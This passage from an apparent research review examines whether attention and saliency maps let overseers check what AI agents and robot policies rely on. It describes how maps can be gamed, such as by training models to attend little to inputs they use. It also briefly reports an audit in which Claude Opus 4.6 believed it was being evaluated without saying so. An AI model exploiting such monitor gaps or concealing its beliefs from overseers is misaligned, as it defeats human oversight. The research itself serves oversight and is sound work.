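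Fang and colleagues use the difference to improve the robot's behaviour, but it could also be used to test whether the instruction affects the current movement. If the difference is close to zero, the instruction has no effect, whatever the attention map looks like. A large difference would be less conclusive, because a random sentence also changes the movement without directing it anywhere useful.

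Changing the instruction does not reveal every shortcut. A policy may use the instruction to repeat a familiar movement or go to a familiar location, without taking enough account of where the object is now. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) moves the object and measures attention from the object's name to its new position. It concludes that shortcuts from the instruction can override visual input. A thorough test would therefore rename the target while keeping the scene fixed, and separately move the target while keeping the instruction fixed.

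### Robot policies improved by reinforcement learning

All the policies in these experiments learned mainly by imitation. Some newer robot policies, such as SimpleVLA-RL, continue training with reinforcement learning, but no published study appears to combine attention maps with knockouts or changed instructions on such a policy.

Training with reward might not teach a robot to use the instruction. If each training scene has only one task, a robot that ignores the instruction can earn the full reward, just as it can match every demonstration. If the task varies within a scene and the reward depends on the instruction, as it could in the Goal suite, a robot that always did the same thing would be rewarded about one time in ten. Reinforcement learning would then favour policies that use the instruction.

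The most informative experiment would start from one imitation-trained policy and continue training two copies with reward, one with a fixed task for each scene and one with tasks that vary. Researchers could then change the requested object and compare each copy's choices and attention maps with those of the original policy. If both copies' maps were equally bright on the object they picked up, but only one copy picked up the requested object, the maps would not show the most important difference between the copies.

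## How the cases compare, and when attention can be used for oversight

Attention maps did well in some of the eight cases and badly in others, partly because the networks differ. The weights may apply to words, places or past frames. A network may also mix these before the attention layer, or let information bypass that layer.

| Case | What the weights apply to | What the network mixes first | Other routes to the output | Tests | Result |
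|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (Jain and Wallace) | Words | The whole text | None | Shuffled, adversarial and uniform weights | Many predictions barely changed; networks that compare two texts needed their weights |
| Text classifiers and transformers (Serrano and Smith) | Sentences or words | Nearby or distant text | None in the classifiers; other positions and heads in transformers | Deleting attended items | Deleting the top item rarely changed the classifiers' decision |
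| Atari agent with a bottleneck (Mott and colleagues) | 540 grid locations | 36 by 36 pixels, and earlier frames | Memory, last action, last reward | Small weights removed; fish pasted in | The agent could do without low-weight areas and reacted to the fish |
| Atari and racing agents (Itaya and colleagues; Tang and colleagues) | Grid locations or image patches | Neighbouring pixels in Atari; nothing in racing | Memory | Mask inverted; scenery changed | Inverting the mask ruined play; the car followed the markings it attended to |
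| Atari agents with saliency maps (Atrey and colleagues) | No attention layer | Not applicable | Not applicable | Objects moved; score display changed | Saliency did not change as people's explanations predicted |
| Minecraft agent (Jucys and colleagues) | 128 recent frames | Still earlier frames, in deeper layers | The current frame's own representation | Memory reset; single outputs removed | The agent needs its memory, but nobody tested a single key frame |
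| π0.5, vision encoder (Zhang and colleagues) | Image patches | The rest of the image | Each patch's own representation; the instruction | Background changed | Attention followed changes in the action, but less closely than masking did |
| π0.5 and OpenVLA, action tokens (*VLA-Trace*; Jiang and colleagues) | Image patches | Image and instruction | The prompt, or image tokens that carry the instruction | Attention knockout; instruction changed | Attention on the right object is compatible with ignoring the instruction |

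Forcing all new information through an attention layer is not enough to make the attention weights explain a model's behavior. The text classifiers and the racing agent both do this, but the weights explained little about many of the classifiers' predictions and a good deal about the car's steering. This is probably because the classifiers' encoder spreads information across the text before the attention layer, while the racing agent applies attention to raw patches of the image.

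Researchers who study text have mostly changed the attention weights, which shows whether the attention layer matters. Those who study game-playing agents have mostly changed the game, which shows what the agent responds to. None of the eight cases includes both tests on the same attended object.

### Four conditions for an informative map

A short calculation shows what has to be true before a bright spot indicates influence. Suppose something at one place in the input changes slightly, for instance because an enemy moves. Treating every quantity as a single number, the output changes by about

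*Δy ≈ F × (Σᵢ aᵢ Δvᵢ + Σᵢ vᵢ Δaᵢ) + R*

Here *F* is how strongly the output responds to the weighted sum, Δ*vᵢ* and Δ*aᵢ* are the changes in each location's value and weight, and *R* is the change in the output that comes through other paths. The attention map shows only the weights *aᵢ*, so it can mislead whenever one of the other quantities matters.

If *F* is close to zero, the map is irrelevant to the output, so attention can be used for oversight only when the output depends on the attention layer. The Atari agent of Itaya and colleagues meets this condition, because inverting its mask ruined its play. Many film-review classifiers do not, because shuffling their attention weights hardly changed the prediction. The condition can also hold for one answer and fail for another in the same network, as in the diabetes classifier.

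*R* also has to be small, meaning few other routes reach the output. In the racing agent, the only other route is the controller's memory. OpenVLA fails this condition, since it still completed 44% of Spatial episodes when its action tokens could not attend to the image.

The third condition is that each attended item still represents one place or moment, so a change at one location should alter only that location's value in the formula. Pham and Cangelosi's Atari agent meets this condition at its attention layer because its first convolutions do not overlap, but Mott and colleagues' agent does not, because its vision core mixes neighbouring locations.

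When these three conditions hold, the formula for a change at place *p* shrinks to

*Δy ≈ F × (aₚ Δvₚ + Σᵢ vᵢ Δaᵢ)*

This still contains the size of the change in the value at *p* and the object's effect on the weights everywhere else, neither of which the map shows. Only an intervention can determine how much they matter. Adding the false lane in the racing game was such an intervention, and the car followed the lane. There is no equivalent test for the key frames in the Minecraft agent's memory.

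The intervention has to be done on the same agent in the same kind of situation. Tang and colleagues trained a new copy of the racing agent on a noisy background, and its bright patches then seemed to mark places to avoid rather than edges to follow. In the chess network, one attention weight supported the correct move both in puzzles the network solved and in many it got wrong. Someone who tested the weight only on solved puzzles would have misread it on the others.

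Of the eight cases, the racing agent comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Its attention map stayed informative even when the agent failed, because it showed that the agent had selected patches covering a cat in the background video.

### What attention maps are good for

A map that fails some of these conditions can still suggest what to investigate. Greydanus and colleagues used blur saliency, rather than attention, to examine Ms. Pac-Man agents that played badly. The maps marked the corridors of the maze, but not the ghosts or Pac-Man. This led them to check the rewards, and they found that the agents received zero reward when a ghost caught them, so nothing directly penalised being caught. The maps didn't prove that the rewards caused the bad play, but retraining the agents with a penalty for being caught would test this.

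An overseer can also use attention to detect changes between two versions of an agent, by running both on the same recorded frames and measuring how far apart their attention maps are, for example with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The overseer needs to know how much maps vary between copies that differ only in their random starting point, since Wiegreffe and Pinter found that this variation can be wide. An unusually large change is a good reason to test the new version. Tests are still needed when the change is small, because the values or the later layers may have changed while the attention weights stayed the same.

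A third use of attention is to choose which moments to test by masking, since these tests are slow. With π0.5, they take 26 seconds for five predictions and more than six minutes for a whole 30-second episode. Testing could be limited to moments when the brightest area of the attention map suddenly moves, or when it falls on an object that the instruction does not name.

Some of the tested moments should still be chosen at random, because a robot that ignores its instruction can have a normal-looking attention map throughout. If a problem affects one moment in ten, ten independently chosen random moments have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one affected moment.

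### What attention maps cannot certify

An agent may have used information from an area even if that area is dark on its attention map. The information may have travelled by another route, or a small attention weight may have multiplied a large value. Researchers have also trained models to give little attention to inputs they depend on. If an overseer approves agents because the forbidden parts of their maps are dark, a developer could therefore pass the test without changing what the agent uses.

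An attention map also cannot prove that an agent acted for the right reason. π0.5's attention from the words "tomato sauce" to the tomato sauce suggested that it was following the instruction, but when Jiang and colleagues asked for a different sauce, they found that it was not. Some errors cannot appear on a map at all. The Minecraft agent's attention weights apply to whole frames, so they could not have shown it confusing a villager with a tree.

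Finally, a sensible saliency map does not guarantee that a policy will behave well in new conditions. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) compares robot policies trained by imitation. The maps of a policy without memory matched human intuition better than those of two policies that use past observations, but those two policies coped better with changed backgrounds. An overseer who chose the policy with the most sensible map could therefore have chosen a less robust one. The maps are a few examples from one task, judged by eye, so they do not show that policies with sensible maps tend to be fragile.

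These limits matter most where people rely on the system. The review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) warns that plausible but unfaithful attention weights can lead people to trust a driving system too much or too little.

### From a map to a decision

In one useful example, Greydanus and colleagues knew in advance what each agent had learned from. They added "hint pixels" to the top of every Atari frame, which encoded the action that a strong expert agent would probably choose. They trained some agents to predict the expert's actions with these hints, and trained control agents in the same way with random hints. All the agents reached at least human-level scores. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but they could by using blur saliency, in all three games.

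Suppose an overseer has two such Breakout agents, does not know how they were trained, and has to decide which may play without hints. The procedure would be the same with built-in attention:

1. **Map.** The overseer compares the agents' maps over many frames. Agent A's map is bright on the hint pixels, and agent B's is not.
2. **Hypothesis.** Agent A copies the hint. If so, it should switch to a different action when the hint names that action and the rest of the frame stays the same. If the pixels are merely distinctive, it should not.
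3. **Intervention.** The overseer takes 200 frames from different episodes, changes each hint to name another action, and reruns both agents. As a control, the overseer makes an equally large change to other pixels along the top edge.
4. **Decision.** Before seeing the results, the overseer decides to reject any agent that switches to the hinted action in more than 5% of frames. Agent A switches in 180 frames and agent B in 4, so the overseer rejects agent A.

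The numbers in this example are invented, and different results would lead to different decisions. If agent A had switched in only 4 frames, the bright pixels would not have justified rejecting it. If agent B had switched in 180 frames, its map would not have shown the problem. The overseer therefore tests both agents, not just the one that looks suspicious.

An agent that never switched in 200 independent frames could still copy the hint up to about 1.5% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent makes many decisions in a game, so the overseer should also let agent B play whole episodes without hints and check its score. Passing would show only that agent B does not need the hints. It might still fail if someone recoloured the bricks, as the DQN agents of Beylier and colleagues did.

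### Whether people can read the maps

Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of one hinted agent and one control agent. Without saliency maps, 11 students said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 18 said so after watching the same videos with maps. About two thirds of the students thought the hinted agent relied mainly on the ball before they saw the maps, and the same share named the hint pixels afterwards.

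This is encouraging, but every student saw the maps second, so part of the improvement may come from watching the videos twice. The fault was also unusually easy to see, because the agent attended to pixels that don't belong in the game. A map of an agent that copies its opponent in Pong would not contain that clue.

A larger study found less benefit. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested 133 people with three Pac-Man agents. One had learned from the normal score, another only from eating power pills, and the third from the normal score with a penalty for being caught. Participants watched short video summaries of each agent, divided into four groups:

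- ordinary moments, sampled at random from play
- the same ordinary moments with saliency maps
- important moments, in which the agent's best action had a much higher expected return than its second-best
- the same important moments with saliency maps

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, not from an attention layer. Participants named up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent, and the researchers scored these choices against answers written beforehand. Participants also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, earning a small bonus if they picked the better player.

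| Measure | Ordinary moments | Ordinary moments with maps | Important moments | Important moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for naming the right objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen (%) | 54 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| Satisfaction when analysing strategy (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Choosing important moments helped more than adding maps. None of the maps' benefits was statistically significant, although the rise from 54% to 65% was close to significant (*p* = 0.062). Maps also seemed to improve people's written descriptions of the agents' strategies, whose scores rose from 1.50 to 2.13 points when the summaries showed important moments (*p* = 0.088). These participants more often noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

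With ordinary moments, the score for naming objects fell by half when people saw maps. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got a *p*-value of 0.965. The same test in the other direction would give about 0.035, so the maps may have misled these participants. Nobody planned that test, and it is one of many possible comparisons, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

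Many participants made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of their explanations in the strategy task mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent with widely spread attention was good because it considered more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. In a shorter account of the study, Huber and colleagues point out that people looking at a map of an image classifier only have to recognise the object behind the answer, but with an agent they also have to work out how the highlighted area affects its long-term strategy.

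Showing an agent's predicted rewards may reveal some faults better than saliency maps do. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compares groups who saw saliency maps, predicted rewards, both, or neither. Eight participants noticed that faulty value estimates made the agent needlessly cautious, and all eight had seen the predicted rewards. Of the 15 who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it predicted that it would die, 10 had seen saliency maps. This is only weak evidence that the maps helped, since two of the four groups saw them and about half of the 15 would be expected by chance.

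### Confidence in wrong maps

None of these studies varied how accurate the maps were. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did, using 200 people and a simulated AI. Each participant saw a wavy line with a heatmap over it. The AI sorted the lines into two classes by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a dip, and the heatmap was supposed to mark that stretch. The line had other peaks and dips of similar size, so people could not find the right stretch without help.

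The researchers moved the highlighted area so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the correct stretch | Predictions correct (%) | Participants who said they understood the AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0 | 59 |
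| 70% | 54.4 | 40 |
| 55% | 52.5 | 37 |

At 85% overlap, people predicted 62.5% of the answers correctly, which was too close to their accuracy with perfect maps to tell whether the small error mattered. At 70% and 55% overlap, they did little better than guessing, yet about four in ten still said they understood how the AI worked. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the maps were fully correct. An overseer's feeling of understanding is therefore a poor way to check whether a map is right.

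A 30% displacement was only 9 points on a line of 200. Maps of Atari agents can be wrong by a comparable amount, because stretching a coarse grid can move a bright spot by a seventh of the screen's width. But people might cope better with a misplaced spot on a game screen, where they can see a ghost beside it. The study also used no real AI. It had no group without heatmaps, so it does not show whether a bad map is worse than no map.

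Of the 51 people who saw perfect maps, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern the AI used.

People may not notice when a saliency map for an image is wrong. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants guessed people's ages using a model's prediction and a saliency map. Obviously faulty maps did not significantly reduce how closely participants followed the model. Participants rated the good maps 5.37 and random ones 4.71 on a seven-point scale. However, the estimates were imprecise, and random maps could have moved guesses as much as a year and a half further from the model's predictions.

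*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. People who saw which parts of a document a model had used could reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They also said they would still double-check strong-looking evidence, but this is weaker evidence than observing them do so. The task also gives readers an advantage that an agent's overseer lacks, because the highlighted part of a document can contain the answer, whereas a highlighted ghost does not show whether Pac-Man should turn left.

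Experts may need checking as well, since Atrey and colleagues warn that researchers' expectations strongly bias how they interpret saliency maps. An overseer could test readers instead of asking whether they find a map helpful. For example, the overseer could have them predict what the agent will do after a specified change to the game, and include some deliberately wrong maps to see whether anyone notices.

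### Attention and other internal monitors

Newer monitors translate a language model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a language model's internal signals in words and a second to reconstruct the signals from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. An attention map shows only where a network read information, so it could not have revealed this belief.

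These descriptions also need independent checks, because training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithfulness. Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models become more capable (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The team therefore sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly.
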